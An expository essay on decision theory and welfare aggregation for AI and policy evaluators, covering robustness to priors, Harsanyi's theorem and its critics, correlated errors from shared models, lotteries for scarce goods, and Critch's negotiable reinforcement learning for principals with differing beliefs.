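Aradillas Fernández and colleagues explain the difference as a game against an opponent who picks the worst prior. The opponent has to pick before the data arrive if the policy maker chooses her rule in advance, but can look at the data first if she chooses afterwards. They recommend neither date, but they show that when m is small enough and k large enough, another rule's worst regret is never higher than the after-data rule's, whatever the trial's true effect is, and is sometimes lower. I see no reason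 for an evaluator who has to approve a policy before deployment to let the opponent see the data first, but she should check that the deployed system doesn't recalculate its worst case after each observation.

### Testing how far a verdict depends on the prior

An evaluator can find out how much a verdict depends on the prior in five steps:

1. Fix the evaluation date, the utilities and the policies to compare, including a simple alternative such as doing nothing.
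2. List the priors that somebody is prepared to defend, with the source of each.
3. Score every policy under every prior, and find the thresholds at which the best policy changes.
4. Compare the policies' worst expected utility and worst expected regret over the whole set.
5. Update every prior on each important observation, and check whether the action that now has the best worst case is the one the policy prescribes.

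In the third step, the evaluator needs to check only the listed priors, not the mixtures of them. A fixed policy's score under a weighted average of two priors is the same weighted average of its scores under each, so its worst case over all mixtures is its worst case over the list. When only one probability is in doubt, the evaluator can check just the two ends of its range.

The second step needs the most care. Adding a prior to the set can only lower a policy's worst case or leave it unchanged, so anyone who can add extreme priors can make almost any active policy look bad. Requiring a source for each prior limits this. Leaving out an inconvenient prior makes a policy look better, so the evaluator should also list the priors she rejected and explain why.

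If the same policy wins under every prior in the set, she can report that result and the range of the policy's scores. At the clinic, the date-limited model's 0.05 reverses the verdict, which a single score of +1.16 would hide. She should report which sources fall on each side of the 0.08 threshold, along with the loss of 0.31 per patient at 0.05 and the gains of 1.16 at 0.2 and 2.14 at 0.3.

It also helps to report how much weight the dissenting prior would need to change the decision. An evaluator torn between priors of 0.05 and 0.2 should treat nobody only if she puts more than about 79% of the weight on 0.05. Even if she can't defend an exact weight, she may be confident that hers is below that.

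Finally, the evaluator should report what evidence would settle the matter. A random sample of 400 patients would estimate the rate of illness with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points if the true rate is 5%, and 1.6 if it is 12%. That is usually precise enough to tell whether the true rate is above or below 8%. If nobody can collect such evidence before the decision, the evaluator should state whether she chose by worst-case utility, worst-case regret or a weighted average of the priors, and which policy she would have chosen under the other rules.

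## Adding up welfare for people who share a prior

The clinic's score for "treat if positive" adds the gains of ill patients to the losses of healthy ones, which assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Economists have a well-known argument for adding gains and losses across people that applies when everyone affected shares a prior and the evaluator uses it too.

The argument starts with the ex ante Pareto principle: if everyone affected expects to do better under one policy than another, the first is socially better. Economists often use a stronger version, which requires only that somebody expects to do better and nobody expects to do worse. The principle is hard to reject, because doing so means sometimes choosing a policy that everyone affected expects to be worse for them.

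### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that this principle leaves little choice about how to combine people's welfare. Suppose that each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, that society does the same with a utility function U of its own, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. If society also respects the stronger Pareto principle, then

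U(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ(x) + β

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in outcome x, each αᵢ is a positive weight, and β is a constant that affects no choice. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. Society's score for a lottery can therefore depend only on the list of people's expected utilities.
2. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries gives each person the average of her two expected utilities. Society also maximises an expectation, so its score for the toss is the average of its two scores.
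3. The same holds for every other mixture of lotteries. Only a weighted sum plus a constant turns averages into averages in this way.
4. Raising one person's expected utility without lowering anyone else's must count as an improvement, so every weight is positive.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later authors to publish a variety of others.

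The theorem is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about equality. Suppose a doctor can give a benefit of 10 to Ann, a benefit of 10 to Bob, or 5 to each. Tossing a coin between Ann and Bob gives each an expected 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the equal split. An evaluator who accepts all of Harsanyi's assumptions must then be indifferent too. If she values "Ann gets 10" and "Bob gets 10" equally, she values the toss as much as either, so she can't prefer the equal split to giving 10 to one person, however much she dislikes inequality.

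She also can't increase a person's weight when that person falls behind. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to machine-learning objectives and points out that the weights stay the same whatever state the world is in and whatever policy the agent follows. Relaxing the Pareto principle slightly doesn't help much either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that small violations still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

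The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because anyone can double the numbers on Ann's utility scale and halve her weight without changing any choice. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds a condition of impartiality, which makes the weights equal, but equal weights mean something only if the evaluator has already put everyone's utilities on a common scale. The economist Peter Hammond makes such a comparison in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019) when he says that a few euros a rich person might spend on better wine are worth less than the same money spent by a poor mother on medicine that could save her child. He regards this comparison as partly an ethical judgment.

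People may also be unsure of their own tastes. A patient who can't decide how bad a side effect would be has several plausible utility functions, and may reserve judgment between two treatments that these functions rank differently. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, require that if nobody considers one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. They prove that society's set of utility functions must then include, for every way of picking one plausible utility function per person, some weighted sum of the functions picked. An AI that settled its principals' doubts by picking one convenient utility function for each would break this rule.

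The assumption of shared probabilities is essential. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can respect both each person's expectations and its own rational evaluation of outcomes when the probabilities are given, but not in general when people form their own.

### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum ignores whether people have had a fair chance. In Fleurbaey's version of Diamond's example, Ann and Bob both want a prize worth 4 to whoever gets it.

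| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |

The sum is 4 in every cell, so Harsanyi's evaluator is indifferent, but the toss seems fairer. An evaluator who gives extra weight to the worse off within each outcome is indifferent too, because somebody always ends up with 4 and somebody with 0.

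Diamond keeps the ex ante Pareto principle but drops the assumption that society maximises expected utility. The evaluator can then apply her dislike of inequality to people's expected welfare, which is 4 and 0 if Ann gets the prize and 2 each if they toss a coin for it.

The philosopher John Broome instead counts fairness as part of what happens to people. If having no chance is a harm worth 1 to Bob, the total is 3 when Ann is given the prize and 4 when they toss for it, so the toss is now better. This saves the theorem but makes it harder to test, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by adding something to the description of the outcome.

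### Expected welfare or welfare in each outcome

An evaluator who wants to give priority to the worse off can add up the square roots of people's welfare. Raising someone from 0 to 1 then counts as much as raising someone else from 1 to 4. The result depends on whether she takes the square roots of people's expected welfare or of the welfare they end up with. Suppose two people can each have 0.45 for certain, or take a gamble in which each has an even chance of 1 or 0. The gamble may give them the same outcome or opposite outcomes.

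| Method | 0.45 each for certain | Both get 1 or both get 0 | One gets 1, the other gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected welfare | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ex ante: roots of expected welfare | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ex post: expected sum of roots | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected equal equivalent | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Everyone expects 0.5 from either gamble, so the ex ante Pareto principle ranks both gambles above the certain 0.45. Ex post welfare evaluation ranks the certain option higher, at 1.34 compared with 1 for either gamble.

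This preference is hard to defend when the two people share the same fate. The gamble creates no inequality, yet the evaluator is more cautious on their behalf than they are themselves. Fleurbaey considers the reply that society should avoid catastrophes in which everyone loses at once. He suspects this reply appeals to people because a catastrophe could also prevent later generations from existing, and says the evaluator should include those generations in the calculation from the start.

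The ex ante method looks worse when one group gains if another loses. Fleurbaey imagines a change in climate that will benefit either the polar regions or the tropics at the other's expense, and will make the distribution of welfare much worse in both cases. If nobody's expected welfare falls, an evaluator who considers only expected welfare will judge the change harmless, even though she knows she will regard the result as a disaster.

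Fleurbaey's own method, in the last row of the table, avoids both problems. For each outcome, the evaluator finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. She then takes the expected value of these levels. With square roots, she finds each level by averaging the square roots of people's welfare and squaring the result. Two people at 1 are equivalent to 1 each, but one person at 1 and one at 0 are equivalent to only 0.25 each. The method therefore accepts the gamble when the two people win or lose together and rejects it when one wins and the other loses.

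However, the choice can now depend on people it doesn't affect. If we add a third person whose welfare is 0 whatever the evaluator chooses, the shared gamble still scores higher, at 0.222 to 0.2. If that person's welfare is 1 instead, the certain option scores higher, at 0.609 to 0.556. The third person could have died centuries ago, so an evaluator might have to research the welfare of the dead before choosing a health policy.

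### Consistency over time

Hammond, like Roger Myerson and Broome, criticised ex ante egalitarianism as inconsistent over time. As with the coin toss over the facility, an evaluator who recalculates people's expectations after each toss will always want to toss again, so neither Ann nor Bob would ever get the prize. Ex post welfare evaluation avoids this problem.

According to Fleurbaey, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered in 1992 that the evaluator can calculate expected welfare at one relevant date and let later decisions depend on what has happened since. After one fair toss, she has no reason to hold another. An updateless agent avoids reversing its plans in much the same way, by keeping its evaluation date fixed. The evaluator then has to know the history, because she treats Bob differently if he has lost a toss than if he never had a chance. That seems acceptable for a prize, since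 most people would also tell a loser who wanted another toss that he'd had his chance. But the answer doesn't help with the climate example, where the evaluator could foresee from the start that she would dislike every possible result.

Hammond and Broome wanted to keep adding up people's utilities and to build the evaluator's concern for distribution into each person's utility. Fleurbaey finds this elegant but incomplete, because nobody has fully worked out how to do it, and some simple ways of doing it amount to ex post egalitarianism.

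### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. In their example, Adam and Bill are ten-year-olds who will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can give both boys one of two medicines. The first would leave each with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8. The second would let one keep full sight, worth 1, and leave the other severely impaired, worth 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to be the one who keeps full sight, so the second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each.

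Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa gives enough extra weight to the worst off that she would choose the equal medicine if she knew Bill would be the unlucky one. She would also choose it if she knew it would be Adam. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose it now.

Teresa could defend the risky medicine by telling each boy that she had weighed his chances as a guardian concerned only with him would have. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that such a guardian would agree only out of ignorance, since if both boys had fully informed guardians, one would object. They add that if Teresa knew Bill would lose but his guardian didn't know, she couldn't justify the risky medicine to Bill by pointing out that his guardian had agreed to it.

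Whether Teresa would choose the equal medicine with full information depends on how strongly she favours the worst off. The risky medicine has the higher total in both states, 1.65 against 1.6, so an evaluator who adds utilities would choose it even with full information. So would one who adds the square roots of utilities, by 1.81 to 1.79. The argument therefore shows only that someone who already cares enough about equality to choose the equal medicine under certainty shouldn't abandon that choice just because she doesn't know who will lose. It doesn't give anyone a reason to care about equality.

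The argument also doesn't apply to people who share a fate. When the gamble gives both people 1 or both 0, Teresa would take it if she knew they would win and choose the certain 0.45 if she knew they would lose. What she would choose with full information depends on the outcome, so she can't infer from it what to do now. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say the same about decisions that affect only one person. Respecting individual expectations has the strongest support in these cases, and someone who still prefers the certain 0.45 needs another argument.

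Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that someone who acts as each person's agent may have good reason to choose what each person can expect to benefit from. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harm to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefit, even though screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think doctors acting purely as these women's agents shouldn't recommend screening if each woman can expect it to do her more harm than good. Public officials, however, are also responsible for how health is distributed, so they may sometimes reject an option that is slightly better in expectation for everyone. The same distinction seems reasonable for an AI, depending on whether it is advising one patient or allocating a health service's budget.

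### How the description of a person changes her prospects

The ex ante Pareto principle refers to what each person can expect, but this can depend on how the evaluator describes that person. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (Mahtani, 2020) traces the problem to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's observation that someone can believe something about the evening star without believing it about the morning star, although both are Venus.

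Suppose Alice and Belinda are waiting in separate rooms at a clinic. The doctor knows that the patient in room 1 is ill and the patient in room 2 is healthy, but she doesn't know which woman is in which room. She has to treat both or neither.

| Person | Expected welfare if she treats both | If she treats neither |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | +3 | 0 |
| Belinda | +3 | 0 |
| The patient in room 1 | +10 | 0 |
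| The patient in room 2 | −4 | 0 |

The table describes the same two people by name and by room. Both expect to gain from treatment when they are identified by name, so the ex ante Pareto principle supports treating them. But one of them expects to lose when they are identified by room, and then the principle doesn't settle whether to treat them. The doctor uses her own probabilities in both cases and the total is 6 either way, so she can't resolve the conflict by correcting her prior.

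Mahtani argues that privileging one way of picking people out, such as by name, is itself a moral choice, whereas the principle was supposed to need only a concern for each person's prospects. The evaluator also cannot easily exclude artificial descriptions. If a coin has rolled under the sofa, "the person who is Alice if it landed heads and Belinda if it landed tails" describes a real woman, and somebody who has looked under the sofa could tell the doctor a lot about her.

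Mahtani considers two ways to complete the principle. On the weaker test, one policy is better than another if there is at least one set of descriptions under which everyone's prospects are better. This is almost the same as maximising total expected welfare, because the evaluator can nearly always find descriptions that spread the total evenly. For example, if six people have prospects of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, she can use an unseen roll of a die to define six new descriptions, each equally likely to fit any of the six people. The expected welfare under each description is then 2. Only someone who already accepted utilitarianism would want to read the principle this way, so Mahtani prefers the stronger test, which requires a policy to be better under every set of descriptions.

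This stricter test removes the conflict over Adam and Bill. Teresa can also describe them as the boy who will keep his sight and the boy who won't, with prospects of 1 and 0.65 under the risky medicine. The second boy would be better off with 0.8, so the stricter principle doesn't recommend the risky medicine. But in the shared gamble, both people get the same in every state, so each expects 0.5 under any description, and adding the square roots of final welfare still violates the principle.

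Requiring agreement under every description may be too strict a test. In another of Mahtani's examples, Martha can have 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0, while Neil has 15 whatever happens. When the two are identified by name, the gamble is better for Martha, who expects 4.5 from it, and makes no difference to Neil. But the person described as "Neil if Martha would win, and Martha if she would lose" expects 7.5 with the gamble and 9.5 without it. An evaluator who applies the test therefore can't use the principle to recommend the gamble, though many people will think the principle should apply here because only Martha has anything at stake.

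An evaluator can at least choose deliberately how to describe the people affected. A table of expected benefits by patient name may show gains for everyone, while a table by age, postcode or amount of missing data shows that some group has an expected loss. She should report both, because people in that group could reasonably complain if they learned they were in it.

### When one model decides for many people

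When many institutions use the same model, its mistakes are correlated, but a sum of expected welfare doesn't reflect this. Suppose one model treats everyone and, because of a hidden flaw, either everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 0, with equal probability. With separate doctors who made independent mistakes, each person would have the same chances, but about half would get 1 and half would get 0. Both cases have the same sum of expected welfare and the same expected sum of square roots, because the expectation of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated. Fleurbaey's equal equivalent is 0.5 per person for the shared model and about 0.25 for the separate doctors, so the shared model ranks higher by that measure. Someone who most wants to avoid a disaster that affects everyone would choose the separate doctors. The evaluator has to decide how to weigh equality against avoiding such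 a disaster.

Correlation is more clearly harmful when it affects several decisions about the same person. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same pool of equally good applicants. If they all use the same ranking, a quarter of the applicants get four interviews and three-quarters get none. If each employer chooses by its own lottery, only about 32% get none. An applicant who doesn't know her rank expects one interview in either case, but the first interview probably matters most. If an applicant's utility is the square root of her number of interviews, it averages 0.5 with the shared ranking and about 0.81 with separate lotteries. Harsanyi's sum is therefore higher with the lotteries, which is a reason to prefer them without any appeal to fairness. If the employers agreed to interview a different quarter each, every applicant would get one interview and the average would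 be 1, but competing employers are unlikely to coordinate.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, measure this harm with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. They cite studies on decision-makers who make mistakes about the same people, and a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, HireVue. The report shows that the conditions for systemic exclusion exist, but not how many applicants it affects. A vendor may customise its model for each company, which could make the companies' rejections overlap less.

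Exclusion can also build up over time. Hospitals often allocate scarce treatment by predicted survival, which depends partly on whether a patient could afford treatment in the past. A patient who is refused treatment once is then more likely to be refused again, even if each prediction is accurate.

### Allocating by lottery

Jain and colleagues propose that institutions distribute many scarce goods partly by chance. They follow Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a good, meaning that fairness gives a reason for them to receive it. Everyone with a claim should have some chance of receiving the good, and people with stronger claims should have a better chance. In the simplest version, each person's chance in each draw is the strength of her claim divided by the total strength of the claims still unmet.

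For a single allocation, a lottery can't have a higher expected utility than the best fixed choice, because its expected utility is an average of those of the fixed choices. Suppose one patient would survive with probability 0.51 if given a kidney, and another with probability 0.49. A lottery weighted by these figures gives an expected survival of 0.5002, compared with 0.51 for always choosing the first patient. Broome would say that the second patient deserves a chance, since his claim is almost as strong.

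If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the lottery still lowers expected survival by 0.0098. Jain and colleagues use this case to present an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, that it would be very unfair if the second patient won. Since the average effect is unchanged, the objection rests on how badly the first patient would be treated if he lost, not on that average.

Their answer is to draw lots only among people near the cutoff. For example, an institution could give half its places to the people with the strongest claims and draw lots for the other half among the next strongest. In a simulation where a quarter of people were selected and claims followed a normal distribution, this lowered expected utility by about 2% and the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. The simulated decision-makers' estimates differed very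 little, though, and employers who already disagree about applicants would gain less from a lottery.

A lottery may reduce accuracy even less when predictions are poor. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year, so that those people could get help first. When they selected the quarter of people with the highest predictions, about 63% of the selections were correct. They then trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and drew lots for the remaining places, weighting each person by the share of models that had selected her. With one type of model, the lottery decided about a third of the places, and the share of correct selections fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

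Jain and colleagues don't recommend lotteries everywhere. A court has to determine whether each defendant is guilty, and defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals. A lottery wouldn't make sense at the clinic either, because there is enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. They also reject the idea that inconsistent human judges already provide enough randomness, because social biases can make the judges' mistakes fall repeatedly on the same groups.

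If several institutions use lotteries, an evaluator should check that they draw separately. If a vendor gave every employer the same ranking and the same random numbers, each lottery could look fair on its own, but every employer would reject the same applicants.

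## Serving people whose priors differ

Harsanyi's argument for a fixed weighted sum of utilities assumes that everyone shares a prior. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's camera. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this policy to an even split.

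*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses this example to show how a machine should act for principals who disagree about the facts. Critch is mainly concerned with larger cases, such as two nations that could build one powerful AI together or race to build their own. They are more likely to share a system if its policy looks good to both. *New paper*, the announcement of the result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, adds that AI developers disagree widely about how hard alignment is.

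### The weighted coin

In Critch's setup, two principals, Alice and Bob, each have a utility function and a model of the world. The model describes the possible states, how the machine's actions change them and what the machine will observe in each. The two models need to share only the machine's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of steps. Let V₁(π) be Alice's expected utility from policy π under her own model, and V₂(π) be Bob's under his. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both.

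Now plot every policy as a point, with V₁ on one axis and V₂ on the other. The machine can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies for good, so any point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable. The points therefore fill a convex polygon. A policy lies on the polygon's upper-right boundary exactly when it maximises

w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π)

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are at least 0 and sum to 1.

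This sum is also the expected utility of π in a single fictitious world. Before anything happens there, a coin lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ and on "Bob" with probability w₂, and the machine does not observe the result. The world then works as the named person believes, and that person's utility function counts. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal for the two principals exactly when it is ex ante optimal in this fictitious world for some pair of weights.

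### How the weights move

The fictitious world has only one prior, so the machine can find its policy by choosing the best action after each observation. Let h be the history of observations and actions so far.

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on person j is proportional to wⱼPⱼ(h), where Pⱼ(h) is the probability that person j's model gave to the observations in h, given the actions the machine took.
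2. If the coin landed on person j, action a is worth Eⱼ[Uⱼ | h, a], which is person j's own expectation of their own utility.
3. The machine therefore picks the action a that maximises

w₁P₁(h) E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂P₂(h) E₂[U₂ | h, a]

The expectations are calculated assuming that the machine will follow the same rule at every later step, so one can work out the policy backwards from the last step. The rule extends to any number of principals.

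The machine judges each person's utility by that person's own beliefs, and a person's weight grows relative to the other's if their model better predicted the machine's observations. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal. After the robot sees red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the robot later sees a second red cake, and both principals thought the two colours were independent, the weights become 81 to 1.

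Both principals accept this because each expects their own weight to increase. Alice expects her share of the weight after one observation to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bob expects the same for his share, although the two shares must add up to 1.

Critch compares the process to settling bets. If the machine could still shift its priorities in a way both principals would welcome as a bet, its policy isn't Pareto optimal. Neither principal needs to care otherwise about the subject of the bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, which makes his birth year matter to whoever holds the money.

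Small disagreements add up if the machine runs for long. Suppose Alice gives some daily event a probability of 55% and Bob gives it 45%, and Alice is right. After a year, the weights will typically be about 1,500 to 1 in her favour. The machine would then serve Alice almost exclusively, even if the event had nothing to do with what either of them wanted from the machine.

When both principals are wrong, the weights also come to favor whichever one is luckier. Suppose the robot divides ten cakes, each equally likely to look red or green. Six reds and four greens would move equal weights to 81 to 1, and a result at least that uneven, in either direction, happens about three times in four.

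If a principal gives an observation probability zero and the machine then makes that observation, the principal permanently loses all weight. Critch and Russell point out that if both principals had ruled the observation out, the machine may do anything. Principals should therefore use models that give some probability to everything the machine could observe.

### Why fixed weights can't produce the bet

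Fixing Alice's share of the weight at some number r would not give the same result. The robot would update on what it sees, then maximise r times Alice's updated expectation plus 1 − r times Bob's. Since the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys cake, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r), whether the robot sees red or green.

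| Alice's fixed share r | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake or halves it | 20 at most | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Halves the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake or halves it | 20 to 30 | 20 at most |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

For the bet to be best, r would have to be at least 2/3 after red and at most 1/3 after green. Letting the colour break ties doesn't help, because no single value of r makes both "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" best. Under every fixed share, at least one of Alice and Bob expects 20 or less, compared with 27 from the bet.

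A machine that added up expected utilities under an average of their beliefs wouldn't choose the bet either. It would split the cake evenly, because under any single prior about the colour, the even split has a total expected utility of 40 and the bet has 30. Some economists conclude that such bets shouldn't count as improvements.

Like a policy-aligned AI, the machine uses only the product of a person's probabilities and utilities, so it can't distinguish a bet from an exchange in which each person gets cake when they most enjoy it. Suppose Carol thinks red and green equally likely but values a whole cake at 54 if it looks red and 6 if it looks green, and half a cake at 36 and 4 respectively. Her products are the same as Alice's (for example, 0.5 × 54 = 0.9 × 30), so a machine with the same starting weights would treat her and Alice the same.

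Critch's machine can serve both people because it doesn't use a single set of beliefs and a single utility function for the pair. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows how limited the alternatives are when people hold sets of priors and prefer one option to another only if it does better under every prior in their set. If people's preferences are diverse enough, a planner who also judges options this way, and who follows the group whenever its members agree, can give everyone a positive weight only if all their sets overlap. If Alice's probabilities for red run from 0.8 to 0.95 and Bob's from 0.05 to 0.2, at least one of them must get a weight of zero.

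### Two runs on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, prove the same theorem and test a machine that follows it in FrozenLake, a simulated grid where each move takes an agent one square north, south, east or west. In the slippery version, each move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes the ice isn't slippery. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery. Desai and colleagues compute the policy with point-based value iteration, an approximation method, using 331 sample values for the agent's belief about which principal's model holds.

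In the first run, the ice wasn't slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. The first principal's model gave each success a probability of 1 and the second's gave it 0.8, so eight successes multiplied the odds in the first principal's favour by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal's model gave failure a probability of 0, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

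The agent behaved as the theorem predicts, but this is a modest test. A principal with a correct model can also lose weight by chance, since eight moves in a row succeed on slippery ice about 17% of the time. In that case the second principal's weight would recover completely at the next slip, because the first principal gave slips zero probability. If both principals were uncertain about the ice, a slip would not guarantee a full recovery.

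Reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* liked the idea more than the evidence. One called it "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would accept a Pareto optimal policy that favours someone else, since they often prefer a fairer one that is worse overall. Two criticised the test environment because the agent always knows where it is, while the theory covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. One also objected to the name, because the agent computes its policy from models it already has and doesn't learn from reward.

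They also worried that people may be unwilling to state their beliefs or unable to do so precisely enough, and one reviewer suggested looking at methods for imprecise probabilities. The formula needs a single number for each Pⱼ(h). If Alice can say only that red has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, her weight after one red observation could be anywhere from 6 to 9 times Bob's.

### Knowing each other's beliefs

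Critch assumes that both principals know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and so on, and that neither wants to change their mind further. He calls this assumption critical. If Bob has looked into the kitchen and Alice hasn't, she should treat his confidence in green as evidence. Once she has learned everything he knows, they may agree about the colour and have nothing to bet on.

Bob may want something in return for telling her. Critch suggests that Alice could give up some of her starting weight in exchange, but he doesn't say how to decide how much. He also considers having each principal state what they would believe given each possible belief of the other, then looking for a pair of beliefs at which neither would change their belief. There may be several such pairs, with no obvious way to choose between them.

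### Reporting beliefs honestly

One of the reviewers thought the method might discourage cheating, because a principal gains weight by supplying a model that predicts well. It does discourage some lies, but the cake example shows that others benefit the liar. Suppose Alice tells the robot that she thinks red and green are equally likely, and Bob honestly reports 90% for green. With equal starting weights, red moves the odds to 5 to 1 in Alice's favour, so she still gets the whole cake. Green moves them only to 1.8 to 1 in Bob's favour. He needs more than 2 to 1 to get the whole cake, so the robot halves it. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29.

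| Reports to the robot | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 27 | 27 |
| Only Alice claims 50/50 | 29 | 18 |
| Only Bob claims 50/50 | 18 | 29 |
| Both claim 50/50 | 20 | 20 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if both hide their confidence, they are back to halving the cake. Critch lists honest reporting as an open problem and notes that principals could also exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

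A rule that gives people no reason to lie may be unable to compromise between them. Sprumont (2016), in *Strategy-proof choice of acts*, studies rules for two people under which nobody ever gains by misreporting beliefs or utilities, and which never pick an outcome that is inefficient once the facts are known. Such a rule must always pick some person's favourite outcome, and *Strategyproof Choice of Acts* finds the same for larger groups, although the person may differ from state to state. The rule would never halve a cake, because nobody's favourite outcome is to get half. These theorems cover every possible combination of beliefs and utilities, so a robot might be able to do better if its owners' liking for cake were already known.

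### Fallback options

A Pareto optimal policy isn't necessarily acceptable to every principal. Critch notes that serving the first principal and ignoring the second is Pareto optimal. Each principal will refuse a policy they expect to leave them worse off than if negotiations failed.

If Bob could expect 28 without Alice, he would turn down the bet, which is worth 27 to him. He would accept a policy that splits the cake equally after red and gives it all to him after green, which is worth 29 to him and 18 to Alice. If 18 is too little for her, the robot could toss a fair coin at the start to choose between this policy and the bet, so that Bob expects 28 and Alice 22.5.

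The weights can't specify that compromise. The recursion selects the bet when Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, and the policy that favours Bob when her weight is slightly below 2/11. At exactly 2/11 the two policies tie, as does every mixture of them, so the principals have to specify the coin toss separately. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly to curve the polygon's boundary, so that each pair of weights selects a single point.

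### When the loser wants to reopen the deal

Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on the bet and the robot sees a red cake. The robot has no reason to change its plan, because in its fictitious world the policy that was best beforehand is still best. Alice has no reason to change it either. But Bob is about to get nothing, and he would get 20 if they went back to halving the cake.

Bob also has a plausible argument. He has seen the red cake too, and he may now agree with Alice about every future event. If they negotiated afresh with equal weights and their current beliefs, the robot would halve the cake. An auditor who arrived now and knew only those beliefs would see no reason for the robot to give Alice nine times Bob's weight. The difference comes from what they predicted earlier, so the principals need to record their priors and starting weights before the robot makes its first observation.

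Alice can reasonably refuse to halve the cake, because halving it would make her worse off by 10 and Bob accepted the risk. But if either principal can stop the robot and force an even split, the loser always will, and the deal fails. Both then get 20, which is 7 less than each would expect, by their own beliefs, from a deal they could rely on.

A penalty for breaking the agreement would hold Bob to the full bet only if it were at least 20. With a penalty of 12, breaking the agreement would leave him with 8, so the principals can still make a smaller bet, in which the robot gives the winner the whole cake with probability 0.6 and otherwise halves it. The loser then expects 0.4 × 20 = 8 from staying in and gains nothing by leaving, if they must decide before the robot draws lots. The winner expects 26, so each principal expects 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 8 = 24.2 beforehand.

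Desai and colleagues were concerned that a losing principal might end the cooperation, so they ran 100 simulations from each position in their two runs, using the losing principal's own model of the ice, to estimate the prospects as that principal would see them. In the first run, the second principal still expected a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the agent turned away from it, when that expectation fell sharply. The expectation probably lasted that long because someone who believes the ice is slippery keeps expecting a slip that would decide the outcome in their favour. In the second run, the first principal lost hope at the first slip.

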